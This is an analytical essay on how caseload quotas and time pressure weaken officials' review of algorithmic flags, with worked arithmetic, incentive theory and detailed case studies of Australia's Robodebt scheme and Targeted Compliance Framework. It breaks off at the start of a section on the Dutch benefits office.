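# How caseload quotas and time pressure weaken human review of algorithmic flags in public agencies

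## What nominal review is and how a caseload sets the time for it

Public agencies that pay benefits, collect taxes or recover debts use software to flag people or cases for suspected error, fraud or overpayment. Some flags come from a fixed rule, such as an income limit. Others come from a data match, which compares what a claimant reported with what an employer or tax office holds, or from a statistical model that scores every case for risk. A flag is not proof on its own, and agencies commonly say that an official examines each one before anyone loses money over it. The public depends heavily on that examination for protection against bad rules and bad matches.

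Review is nominal when a human check is formally required but has little chance of changing the automated result. Officials may lack the training to question the software, the authority to overrule it, or a screen that shows them the evidence. They may also lack time, because the agency sends them more flags than they can examine in the hours they have. Staff cuts, backlogs and caseload quotas (the number of cases an official or team must complete in a day or week) all reduce the time available for each flag. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts from matched income data, is probably the best-known example of this pressure.

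### From flag to decision

In an invented case, a part-time cleaner receives a housing benefit and has declared one employer. Overnight, the agency's software compares her claim with tax records, finds two employers, and adds a flag to a work queue. Days later, an official opens the flag. The screen shows the mismatch and an estimate of the overpayment, and the official can confirm or dismiss the flag.

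Her employer changed its name in March, and the tax office holds both names. To find that out, the official has to open her payslips, notice that the two companies share a registration number, and perhaps phone her. Suppose that takes twenty-five minutes, while confirming the flag takes one. If the official confirms it, the system sends her a letter and starts deducting money from her payments. She can appeal if she understands the letter. The review time is the working time from opening her file to deciding the case.

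An official is there because software applies its rule only to the fields it has, and the name change was not in a field. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the arrangement as an attempt to combine the consistency of a machine with the official's attention to individual circumstances. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green thinks the whole approach rests on the untested assumption that people can do the job these texts give them, and he notes that even a token human step satisfies the letter of many such laws.

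Agencies often buy these systems to save staff time, but *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about general-purpose AI in policing, argues that meaningful oversight needs the same time and expertise that the purchase was meant to free. The point is weaker for a data match, where the software does something new, since no official could compare two million records by hand. But each flag still takes twenty-five minutes to check, and an agency that counts the flags as savings in its business case may well have left those minutes out.

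### Removed review, batch approval and hurried review

The cleaner can lose the protection of a human check in quite different ways.

Under *removed review*, the automated result takes effect with no official looking at the case. For example, a program finds a mismatch in a person's records, a contractor prints the debt notice, and no official opens the file until the person calls to complain.

In *batch approval*, a reviewer decides many cases with one instruction or click, without looking at each file. A team leader with a list of 400 flags on the screen, including the cleaner's on row 212, glances at the total, selects all and approves. In some sense a human has decided the cleaner's case, although nobody has opened her payslips.

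In *hurried review*, an official looks at each case too briefly to examine the evidence. For example, an official with four minutes for the cleaner's file opens it, sees two employer names and one declaration, and confirms the flag without reading the payslips two screens further on.

The letter that reaches her is identical in all three, which is one reason people confuse them, but they need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers does not fix removed review, because the process never sends them the case. A ban on fully automated decisions covers removed review but may not cover the team leader's batch approval. They also leave different records. Removed review leaves no reviewer's name on the file, batch approval leaves hundreds of decisions with the same time stamp, and hurried review leaves a log that looks normal until somebody checks the durations. Writers on AI oversight often use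 a coarser division. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in systems built on language models, separates "ceremonial" sign-off from substantive review and reports repeated warnings that overload turns substantive review into ceremonial sign-off. That is true, but "ceremonial" covers both the official with four minutes and the team leader with none.

### The arithmetic

A caseload fixes the average review time by simple division:

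average minutes per case = (reviewers × productive minutes per day) ÷ flags per day

Productive minutes are the minutes left for casework after meetings, phone duty, training and forms, and they can be far fewer than the minutes the agency pays for. Suppose an office receives 300 flags per day and has 60 reviewers, each with 300 productive minutes per day. The reviewers have 18,000 minutes for 300 cases, or an hour per case. Now suppose the agency connects a new data source and flags rise tenfold, while a savings programme cuts the staff by a third.

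| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 60 | 40 |
| Productive minutes per day, whole office | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Flags per day | 300 | 3,000 |
| Average minutes per case, if the office keeps up | 60 | 4 |
| Cases decided per day at 60 minutes each | 300 | 200 |
| Daily growth of the backlog at 60 minutes each | 0 | 2,800 |

Together, the two changes divide the review time per case by fifteen, though neither looks absurd on its own. If the officials keep spending an hour on each case, the backlog grows by 2,800 cases a day and passes 50,000 within a month. After a year of 250 working days it reaches 700,000, and the same 40 people would need fourteen years to clear it even if no new flags arrived. To spend an hour on every case without a backlog, the agency would need 600 reviewers.

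So something gives. The agency can let the backlog grow, which at this scale it cannot do for long. It can take flags out of the reviewers' queue, which is removed review. It can decide most of them in bulk, or it can accept four minutes. The three weak forms of review are, on this view, three ways of balancing one equation. (A fourth way is to send out only the 200 most solid flags a day and drop the rest. Nothing in the arithmetic rules it out.)

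Hiroki Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the same constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items needing review, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, either some items get no review or each gets less, and both make reviewers less likely to catch an error. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. He wrote it for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where outsiders decide how much work arrives, and he excludes settings where the institution controls its own caseload.

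That exclusion matters here because a benefits agency usually does control its flags, having chosen the data source and set the threshold. A recession can bring in more new claims than an office can handle, but a tenfold rise in data-match flags comes from managers' decisions, which they could reverse. Some designers have proposed automating the adjustment. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that passes uncertain cases to human experts and, when the experts run short, loosens its error allowance so that fewer cases reach them. This keeps the queue stable, but it also means that which cases a person sees depends on how short of staff the office is.

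The pressure starts before the office is over capacity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) treats human review as a queue with random arrivals. In their model, the average wait contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. This factor is 4 at 80 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent, so an office that looks only slightly busier has waits almost five times as long. At 100 per cent the wait has no limit. An office can therefore have enough minutes for every case and still have a queue long enough to alarm its managers.

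An average also doesn't show how officials divide their time among cases. Each of the 40 reviewers has 75 cases a day, an average of four minutes each. A reviewer might spend half an hour on each of five cases that look odd and about two minutes on each of the other 70. That may be a sensible use of the day, but it gives 70 people about half the average review time.

### Why officials cut checking first

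The caseload arithmetic shows that reviewers must cut time somewhere, but not whether they cut it from checking flags or from letter-writing, record-keeping or lunch breaks.

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the classic account of how teachers, police officers, welfare workers, judges and other public employees deal with people case by case. They are supposed to respond to each person individually, but their caseloads make that impossible, so they develop routines, sort people into familiar types and save their effort for a few. Lipsky, a political scientist, cites an observer who found that one American court, which heard both serious and minor charges, spent a minute or less on 72 per cent of its cases. He lists "rubber-stamping", or accepting somebody else's judgement to avoid making one's own, among the ways of saving effort. In 1980 that judgement came from another official,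 perhaps a psychiatrist or a clerk. Accepting an algorithmic flag fits the description at least as well, because the flag already contains a conclusion.

Lipsky also explains why accuracy in particular suffers when officials save time. Managers can count closed cases, but they can hardly tell whether a decision was right, because the official makes it in private and also writes the record that anyone would later use to judge it. Officials then shift their effort towards whatever the organisation counts. In his stock example, an employment office began to rate its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, and the counsellors turned to the clients who were easiest to place.

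The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this kind of drift into a theorem. Translated from their example (a building contractor) to a review office, it goes as follows. An official divides attention between closing cases, *c*, and getting them right, *a*. The personal cost of the work depends only on the total, C(*a* + *c*), so a further minute is equally tiring wherever it goes. The agency can measure closures but not accuracy, and it rewards the official with a fixed amount β plus α for each unit of measured closure. Leaving out the noise in the measurement, the official's payoff is

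α*c* + β − C(*a* + *c*)

Moving one minute from *a* to *c* leaves the total unchanged, so the cost stays the same and the payoff rises by α. This holds for every minute, so whenever α is above zero, an official who maximises this payoff moves all of them and *a* falls to zero. If α is zero, the official gains nothing by favouring closures. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work on a flat salary, and within that amount the official is content to split the time however the agency asks. From this they prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no reward for the measured task.

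Public officials seldom earn piece rates, so for them α has to stand for less direct rewards, such as a good appraisal, a renewed contract or staying off the bottom of the team's weekly table. The result *a* = 0 is extreme because the payoff above leaves out any value officials themselves place on *a*, and most care to some degree whether the cleaner really owes the money. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show, in a more general version of the model, that the effect can reverse when the two tasks help each other, as they might if careful decisions led to fewer complaints and reopened files. Still, if the two tasks compete for the same minutes, the more an agency rewards closures while leaving accuracy unmeasured, the less attention officials will give to accuracy.

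Unlike a piece rate, a quota gives the official no incentive to complete more cases once it is met. Even a generous quota may do harm, though. Lipsky argues that workers with a quota have a motive to finish early because they keep whatever time they save, whereas workers without one know that working faster only brings them more cases.

Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar place without any bad incentive. Their reviewer wants to minimise total losses, and glances at each item to judge the probability that it contains an error. Checking is worthwhile only above a threshold,

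π* = θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of a reviewer's minute to everyone waiting in the queue, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk of error, and K is the loss if an error gets through. Congestion raises θ, so the threshold goes up and more items pass with no check at all. In one of their worked illustrations, a shift towards riskier items lengthens the queue and lifts the threshold from a probability of about 11 per cent to about 33 per cent, so the reviewer becomes more selective and lets more moderately suspicious work through unchecked, just when more of the work is likely to be wrong. These are calculations with assumed numbers, and the authors had AI-written drafts in mind, not benefit files. The K in the formula deserves attention all the same. They count harm to customers in it, along with rework and legal exposure. When an agency wrongly confirms a flag, a large part of the loss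 lands on the claimant, and if the agency leaves that part out of its reckoning, K is small and the threshold higher still.

Lipsky doubted that small cuts in caseload change practice much, because workers may still have too many cases to work differently. In the invented office, ten more reviewers would raise the average review time from four minutes to five, but checking the payslips would still take twenty-five.

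### The default outcome

The argument so far implies only that officials check less. Whether the cleaner loses depends on the default outcome, which is what happens to a flagged case if the official does nothing or takes the quickest route to closing it.

In her case the quickest route was to confirm, because the letter was ready, while a dismissal needed evidence and perhaps a phone call. In many other systems, dismissing a flag is quicker. If a flag suggests deliberate fraud, for example, pursuing it might require an interview, a written statement of evidence and a file for the prosecutor, while "no further action" is one click. An official with four minutes will then let most suspects go, including some guilty ones. Patent examiners also need time to find grounds for refusing an application. Naito cites research on American examiners, whose promotions reduce the hours they get per application.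 After such a promotion, they search less, grant more patents, and grant weaker ones.

Audit and documentation rules, as well as time pressure, can make one answer easier to give than the other. Lipsky reports that under the Nixon administration, the federal government audited welfare offices for error but counted only errors that favoured claimants, not wrongful denials, so the safe answer for a worker in doubt was no. An agency creates a milder version of this incentive when it requires written reasons only from officials who override a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and ensuring that overriding flags does not harm the careers of officials measured on throughput. This would make the two answers more nearly equal in effort and risk, but it would also add minutes to every case, which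 an office with only four minutes per case does not have.

### What the theory predicts, and what could test it

If this theory is right, reviewers should spend less time on each flag as flags per reviewer rise, unless the backlog grows instead. An office that took on far more flags with the same staff, tools and mix of cases, without shorter reviews or a larger backlog, would be strong evidence against the theory.

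Agreement with the flag should also rise where confirming is quicker and fall where dismissing is quicker. Agencies often get more flags by lowering a threshold, and the extra flags are usually weaker. Reviewers who examined flags as carefully as before would therefore reject a larger share of them, which would raise the override rate. If that rate falls after such a change, the agency needs to explain why.

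Finally, if time pressure causes the errors, they should favour the default outcome, with false debts where confirming a flag is faster and missed fraud where dismissing it is faster. Fatigue alone would produce errors in both directions. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of examining the evidence oneself, would push officials towards confirming the flag whichever option was quicker. Cases where dismissing is quicker can therefore help distinguish these explanations. If hurried officials still confirm flags in those cases, automation bias is probably the cause, whereas dismissals would probably point to time pressure.

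No single kind of evidence is enough to test these predictions. Time logs are the most direct, and a median of ninety seconds for a file with forty pages of evidence strongly suggests nominal review. But logs show how long a file was open, even if nobody was reading it, and short reviews can also reflect easy cases or better tools. Staff testimony can reveal what logs leave out, such as an instruction to skip the payslips. Because staff may have grievances or reputations to protect, their testimony is stronger when written guides or logs support it.

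Agencies produce the override rate more readily than any other figure, and people misread it in both directions. In the invented office, we can assume that one flag in five is wrong, before and after the change, and that officials never reject a correct flag. We can also assume that they catch 90 per cent of the wrong flags with an hour per case and 10 per cent with four minutes. Before the change, 60 of the 300 daily flags are wrong, and officials correct 54 and miss 6. Afterwards, 600 of 3,000 are wrong, and they correct 60 and miss 540. The override rate drops from 18 per cent to 2 per cent, yet a manager who counts corrections sees slightly more than before. Naito also points out this trap, because institutions respond to the errors they observe, and by definition they don't observe the ones they miss.

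The 2 per cent figure does not by itself prove that review has become nominal. If only one flag in fifty were wrong, diligent reviewers who caught every mistake would produce the same figure. To distinguish diligent review from nominal review, one has to know how many flags were wrong.

A high override rate doesn't prove that human review is working well either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about correction rates in general and recommends reviewing individual cases as well. Green's survey reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which inflated detention. It also reports that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the tool's errors. The override rate alone would not show which group improved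 on the software's recommendations.

To measure how often reviewers decide wrongly, an agency has to give a random sample of decided cases, including both confirmed and dismissed flags, to fresh reviewers who have enough time and do not know the first decision. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues similarly that evaluators should measure what overseers detect, how well they intervene and how long they take, not merely whether an approval step exists. Re-examination is slow and expensive, and it needs the same skilled staff that the office is short of, so agencies are tempted to count successful appeals instead. That count misses errors because claimants who do not understand the letter or are afraid of the agency pay the debt without appealing.

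## Robodebt: staff testimony, productivity guides and time studies

Robodebt is the popular name for the method Australia's federal government used to raise welfare debts between July 2015 and November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. It flagged each mismatch and asked the person to explain it. If the person did not reply, could not account for the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period and treated the average as the person's real income in each fortnight. The software recorded an overpayment wherever the average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, and the debt was the sum of these overpayments.

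Averaging does little harm to someone on a steady wage, but it can create false debts for people who work only part of the year. A hypothetical student lives on benefits and earns nothing from July to December, then works from January to June for $2,000 a fortnight. Her income for the financial year is $26,000. If her employer reported the whole year as the period of employment, the software assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, and she appears to owe money for the thirteen in which she had no job.

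Australian law bases benefits on what people actually earn in each fortnight, so average earnings alone could not prove a debt, as the Federal Court declared in 2019. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. A Royal Commission (a public inquiry with power to compel evidence) heard 115 witnesses about the scheme. Its overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal".

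The scheme's illegality makes it harder to draw lessons about workload, because a debt calculated with an unlawful formula is unsound however long an official spends confirming it. But the department used averaging when nobody had obtained the payslips, and obtaining and reading payslips is the slow part of the job. The scheme can therefore still show how a department handles slow work when it has promised a very large number of results.

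### Twenty thousand files a year, then twenty thousand letters a week

For years before Robodebt, the department had matched its records against tax data, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Compliance officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. The officer checked the file for relevant information and contacted the recipient to try to reconcile the two figures. If that failed, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay records before the department could raise a debt.

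In February 2015, officials proposed to review 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, this would have taken 43 years. They expected the reviews to save $1.1 billion, most of a budget package worth $1.7 billion over five years. To reach that total, each review had to bring in about $1,270 on average, counting those that found no debt. In effect, the budget set a caseload quota for the whole department, and ministers had agreed to it before anyone had evaluated a pilot.

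Another weakness of the quota was that, as the Commission pointed out, the roughly 20,000 files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. Officers had passed over the remaining mismatches as less promising, so careful reviewers should have rejected a larger share of them.

The department planned to have recipients do this work online rather than hire officers for it. Its aim, in the Commission's words, was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement". Staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number, and managers told officers to send callers back to the website. In September 2016, the department moved from a trial with around 1,000 recipients to notifying 20,000 people a week, as many as its officers had once reviewed in a year.

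The department would have needed 50,000 hours a week to give each of those 20,000 people two and a half hours of an officer's time. That is more than 1,300 officers working 37.5-hour weeks on nothing else. The true figure would have been somewhat lower, since some people would have cleared up the mismatch online without help. The estimate still gives an idea of the size of the gap and of why the savings depended on keeping officials out of the process.

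The evidence of pressure at senior level is fairly strong. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the finding that those in charge defined success by "the numbers of reviews completed and the amount of savings achieved". It also quotes the Commission on the "intense pressure" that senior managers applied throughout 2016. This pressure led to briefings that told the minister about unprecedented numbers of reviews but left out staff concerns and system faults. Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, told the Commission that budget targets had made senior staff reluctant to overhaul the scheme. According to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022), those targets required more interventions, the department's term for reviews.

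Harfield's evidence explains why a flawed process was hard to slow down once the number was in the budget, but it doesn't show how long any officer spent on a file.

### Where officials disappeared and where they stayed

Robodebt changed several times, so a claim about its human review can be true of one version but not another. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists four versions: a manual programme that used employers' tax data, the Online Compliance Intervention, the Employment Income Intervention, and Check and Update Past Income.

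In the manual programme of 2015, officers handled the cases, but they could raise a debt from tax data if the recipient did not respond. Only about 40 per cent of recipients in the pilots made contact. From this, the Commission inferred that the department could have expected about 60 per cent of reviews at full scale to end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

The online phase that began in September 2016 clearly removed human review. Software raised debts against people who had not replied, and no officer first checked whether their averaged income resembled their real earnings. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process. To recover debts, the department could order the tax office or a bank to hand over a person's refund or savings, and software generated the vast majority of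 those orders.

Tenille Collins, a director in the department, told the Commission that in December 2016 she switched off automatic debt raising for people who had not answered their letters. *Robodebt royal commission*, a news account of the hearing, gives press criticism and her own misgivings as reasons. She said her superior was furious and screamed at her for about an hour. She believed averaging resumed some months later.

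Officials also returned to the process because the website failed. Recipients could not upload their documents, the site sometimes went down, and people who did get through could not understand the calculations. The department had to bring in large numbers of staff on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms. It also introduced a manual check in 2017. The quota claims reported in the press in 2019 come mainly from this later, staffed part of the scheme.

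Adding staff did not necessarily restore the old review. In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts. According to a summary of her claims sent to the department's head, officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence the person or the employer had already supplied. The minister's office publicly dismissed her allegations as incorrect. The Commission called that response specious and treated the new manual check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

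Colleen Taylor, another staff member, had given a similar warning in early 2016. She objected that managers were telling staff to ignore evidence that no debt existed (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

If these two accounts are right, human review had problems besides lack of time, and in some cases lack of time hardly mattered. An officer with a whole day to review the student's file would still confirm her debt if a manager had forbidden them to use the payslips in it. Some staff also seem to have given up. Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, describes anonymous submissions to the Commission, including one from a worker who had stopped questioning decisions they knew were wrong.

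### Rankings, whiteboards and the BOOST guide

A former compliance officer, using the pseudonym Craig Simpson, gave sworn testimony about targets to the Commission on 3 March 2023. He had worked there from May to December 2015, during the manual programme. He described "a total obsession with getting numbers" and a spreadsheet that ranked officers by how many calls they made and how many debts they raised. He said managers told officers whether they were meeting their targets, but not what the targets were. When he and others raised concerns about the calculations, he said, managers told them in essence to "shut up".

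Simpson left disillusioned after about six months, so resentment may have coloured his account. But he signed a statement under his real name, which was withheld from the public, and the exhibit list in Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 41* (2023) includes both that statement and a record of his employment. His evidence also concerns the period before the online system, so the ranking of staff can't have been a reaction to the backlog and bad press of 2017.

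A ranking with a hidden target may put more pressure on staff than an open quota. Lipsky's worker can meet a quota early and keep the time saved, but an officer who doesn't know the target can't tell when they have done enough. Even if everyone speeds up, someone is still ranked last. If Simpson remembered correctly, the spreadsheet ranked officers by debts raised rather than cases completed. Counting completed cases would reward whichever decision was quicker, while counting debts would reward only decisions that a debt was owed, so an officer who spent an hour proving that the student owed nothing would get no credit for that work.

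In August 2019, six former contract compliance officers made more specific allegations, which YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* retells from another outlet's report. One said that team leaders wanted each person to raise at least 15 debts a week. Another said that the requirement was three finalisations a day and 15 a week, and that managers repeated it daily.

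Both versions give the same number, but they differ on whether it counted debts or finalisations. A finalisation is a completed review, whether or not it results in a debt. Some team leaders may have demanded debts, but it seems at least as likely that the workers used the two terms loosely, since so many of their reviews ended in debts that the difference would rarely have mattered.

Part of the staff's account is supported by a photograph of a whiteboard in a Centrelink office, which listed officers by name with how many debts each had closed and how long they had taken. One officer said that at the daily meetings managers would announce that one colleague had completed only one case that day and another had completed four. People who fell behind had to retrain. Another officer said that managers eventually pushed out those who missed the target.

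One contractor who worked on the phones had 40 seconds between calls to write up her notes. A former officer in New South Wales said she had failed quality checks on a couple of calls for being too empathetic and talking for too long. She said she also lost marks for telling people who had received wrong information "I'm sorry they told you that", because the approved sentence attributed the misunderstanding to the caller. Unlike the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the department did measure quality, but by her account its scoring penalised long conversations. An officer who needed ten more minutes to understand the student's work history would then do worse on both productivity and quality.

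Only one of the six accounts really describes hurried review of a file. The officer said that when figures didn't add up, she took them to her team leader. She thought others, who needed the job, would decide a case "looks okay" and send it off. This is a believable description of rubber-stamping, but it is about her colleagues' work rather than her own. None of the accounts describes batch approval.

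The contractors said the targets were part of BOOST, a management system that the department had adopted on the advice of paid outside consultants. A BOOST guide leaked in 2019 suggests managers thought the work could take as little as two minutes with tax data and ten minutes with payslips. It described finalisations as "the critical measure". The guide is better evidence than a former worker's memory, because managers wrote it for their own use. It also listed the two times side by side, so any officer who read it would know that using tax data was five times as fast.

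The department denied most of this. Its spokesman, general manager Hank Jongen, said that staff on income reviews did not have to finalise a prescribed number each week. He said the whiteboard figures were not debt targets, and that teams discussed finalisations because people deserved a fair and quick outcome. He also denied that BOOST encouraged shortcuts, and said the department expected staff to put quality first.

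Jongen also said that labour-hire firms start "performance recovery plans" when their employees do not meet expectations. A contractor could therefore lose the job for slow work even if the department never issued a quota. One of the six had said something similar, that the department could deny targets all it liked but the team leader set them.

Crikey then found an advertisement from the labour-hire firm Chandler Macleod for debt recovery officers who could "work towards and reach daily KPI's and targets". (KPIs are key performance indicators, the numbers an employer uses to judge staff.) The advertisement did not say which federal government client the job was for, and the firm would not confirm it, but an almost identical advertisement named the department. Jongen replied that the department set no targets for the outcome or number of debts, but that performance measures were "a fundamental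 part of any job" and staff were expected to raise and recover debts efficiently. This second denial covers debts, so a daily target for finalisations would not contradict it.

Together, the whiteboard, the guide, the advertisement and Simpson's evidence make it very likely that managers counted officers' completed work and pressed them to complete more. The figure of three a day is less certain, because it comes from former contractors' accounts, the department contradicted it, and it may have applied only in some offices.

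### How much time three cases a day allows

An officer who finalised three cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day would have two and a half hours for each, far more than the four minutes officials had in the invented housing office. Even if calls, meetings and notes cut the day to five productive hours, the officer would have 100 minutes per case. Taken at face value, then, the allegation does not describe officers deciding cases in seconds.

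Whether 100 or 150 minutes is enough depends on what the work requires. The best measurements come from Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department. In late 2023 and early 2024, it had staff review a random sample of old cases, noting how long each step took. Staff first investigated how the original calculation had been made and whether the file held enough evidence to redo it. If it did, they recalculated the person's entitlement. The agency reported average times for three types of case.

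| Type of case | Investigation | Recalculation | End to end | Three such cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest | 35 min | 56 min | 1 h 31 min | 4 h 33 min |
| Middle | 1 h 18 min | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 48 min | 11 h 24 min |
| Slowest | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 32 min | 4 h 33 min | 13 h 39 min |

An officer could finish three cases of the quickest type in a day and have almost three hours left for phone calls and records, but could not finish three of either of the other types. If Robodebt cases had taken as long, officers could have met the alleged quota easily with simple files but not with difficult ones.

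The agency was studying a different problem from Robodebt. Its staff were correcting *income apportionment*, an older practice for payslips whose pay period did not line up with the Centrelink fortnight. If a payslip showed total earnings but not the days worked, officers had divided the total evenly between the fortnights it touched. Robodebt's method was much cruder and used a tax figure that might cover a whole year. The agency's sample also included debts from 2003 onwards, and most of the debt records it drew were from before 2010. Staff needed paper files for 337 cases, and the archive took 12 weeks to deliver the bulk order. A debt of that age, calculated under old rules, probably takes longer to correct than a two-year-old debt with digital payslips.

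However, the study's averages understate the time a full review would take. The agency told staff not to ask the recipient, an employer or anyone else for information, so the averages leave out the calls and letters that made up much of the old manual review. Of the 714 income updates that had relied on apportionment, only 457, or 64 per cent, had enough evidence on record for a recalculation. To recalculate the rest, someone would have had to find an employer, wait for an answer and perhaps ask again.

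The agency also checked the results. Of 506 recalculations, 194 were inaccurate and needed correction, so about 62 per cent were correct. Of 722 cases checked at the investigation stage, 70 per cent were correct. These staff had had three days of refresher training, written instructions and specialists to ask, and nobody's debt depended on their work. Some may have lacked practice, since according to the lessons from an earlier round, not everyone could use the calculation tool and some were still learning on the job. Many of the errors may also have been small. Still, the results suggest that more time alone would not fix review. Staff who spend hours on difficult calculations still get many of them wrong, and an officer on a short-term contract with a daily target would be unlikely to do better.

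The BOOST time of ten minutes for a payslip case is less than a fifth of the shortest average for recalculation alone. But the guide gave the fastest possible time and the agency measured averages on older debts, so the comparison can't show that managers expected officers to do an hour's work in ten minutes. It does suggest that the guide described favourable cases, in which officers already had the evidence.

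By the guide's figures, an officer who already had payslips would save eight minutes per case by using tax data instead, or 24 minutes over three cases. That is a small saving in a day that allows two and a half hours per case. Not requesting payslips at all saves more time, because an employer may take days to answer and the case does not count as a finalisation in the meantime. The officer with the student's file can average her income today and have one more case on the whiteboard, or write to her former employer and explain tomorrow why the case is still open.

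A daily count therefore rewards averaging even when officers have plenty of time, because the reward depends on whether a case can close that day. A calculation of minutes per case does not capture this. Averaging was also the default outcome, so the quick route produced the debt the agency expected.

The testimony and the guide show that officers had a motive and an opportunity to use averaging to meet the quota, but not how much of the averaging the quota caused. Averaging was official policy, so officers would have done a lot of it without a quota. Neither source compares officers or offices that used the same rules under different targets, or tracks whether officers averaged more often towards the end of a slow week. Either comparison would help separate the quota's effect from the policy's.

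### What the inquiries did about targets

The Senate's Community Affairs committee investigated the scheme before the Royal Commission did, and its terms of reference included staff targets. The Parliament of Australia lists an interim report with a part on the programme's effects on Services Australia staff. The final report, *Accountability and justice* (Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, 2022), groups the committee's findings under automation, averaged income data, people's dealings with the agency, the harm to recipients and the withholding of information, but no heading deals with targets. In the chapter's title, the committee calls the programme "a massive failure of public administration". Its main recommendation, which also appears in the report's subtitle, is for a Royal Commission.

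The Royal Commission heard evidence about targets from Simpson, Harfield and others, and it criticised senior managers for their attention to review numbers and savings. Yet none of the 57 recommendations in its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) mentions quotas for individual staff, a maximum caseload or a minimum review time. Under two of them, Services Australia would consult frontline staff about new programmes and give them better ways to report problems. Under another, senior executives would spend some time doing frontline work.

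The Commission's recommendation closest to the caseload problem was that agencies document the assumptions behind the savings they promise from compliance measures, and give the finance department enough detail to examine them. Had officials done this in 2015, someone might have asked how many officers the 866,857 reviews would need if recipients did not respond online. The question would have been pressing, because most recipients in the pilots did not respond. The government later had to hire those officers, and the Commission cited the cost as one reason the promised savings were never achieved.

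Better feedback from staff is also a sensible remedy, but it relies on managers who want to hear bad news. Simpson, Taylor and the worker who went to the press had all noticed real faults, yet the scheme continued for years. Neilson (2026), in *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*, reports that Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer who says she objected to income averaging, is suing the Commonwealth over how she alleges she was then treated. The official findings against individuals concern more senior people and different conduct. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading other public bodies about the scheme.

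### The Targeted Compliance Framework: removed review without a caseload problem

A later Australian failure superficially resembles Robodebt but has a different cause. The Targeted Compliance Framework monitors whether unemployed people on benefits meet obligations such as job searches and appointments with employment service providers, and those who don't can lose payments. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports that an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Anderson thought the effect on vulnerable jobseekers had probably been "catastrophic".

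The system cancelled the payments automatically, and no official looked at the result before the payments stopped. The Ombudsman explained that the law had changed but nobody had updated the system, so it kept applying the old rule.

Human review was removed here, as in the online phase of Robodebt, but workload does not explain why. The unlawful cancellations averaged about eight a week over those 28 months. At two and a half hours each, one officer could have examined each week's cases in about half a working week. The real queue would have been longer, because a reviewer could not have known in advance which cancellations were unlawful, but there is no sign of a backlog or a quota in the Ombudsman's explanation. A hurried official might not have caught the error anyway, because that required knowing that the law had changed, and an official trained on the old rule would have approved all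 964.

These cancellations show what can happen when a process has no reviewer and the rules around it change, so they should not count as evidence that caseloads weaken human review.

As a remedy, the government announced $44 million, largely to pay for "human decision-makers" who will consider each person's circumstances before anyone reduces or cancels a payment, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Whether those officials have time to do that will depend on how many cases each of them receives. Welfare advocates said extra staff at Services Australia would make "zero difference" to the hundreds of thousands of people whose payments outsourced employment providers put on hold before the new decision-makers see the case.

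## The Dutch benefits office: parliamentary and internal-audit records

In the Netherlands, an office called Toeslagen ("benefits") helps people pay for rent, health insurance, childcare and raising children. Until a reorganisation that began in 2020, it was part of the tax service, the Belastingdienst. Toeslagen pays monthly advances based on what people expect to earn and spend, works out the final amount after the year ends, and reclaims any excess. A year of childcare benefit can exceed €10,000, so the reclaims can be large. Toeslagen's harsh treatment of parents, many of whom had made only small mistakes, became a national scandal and led the government to resign in January 2021.

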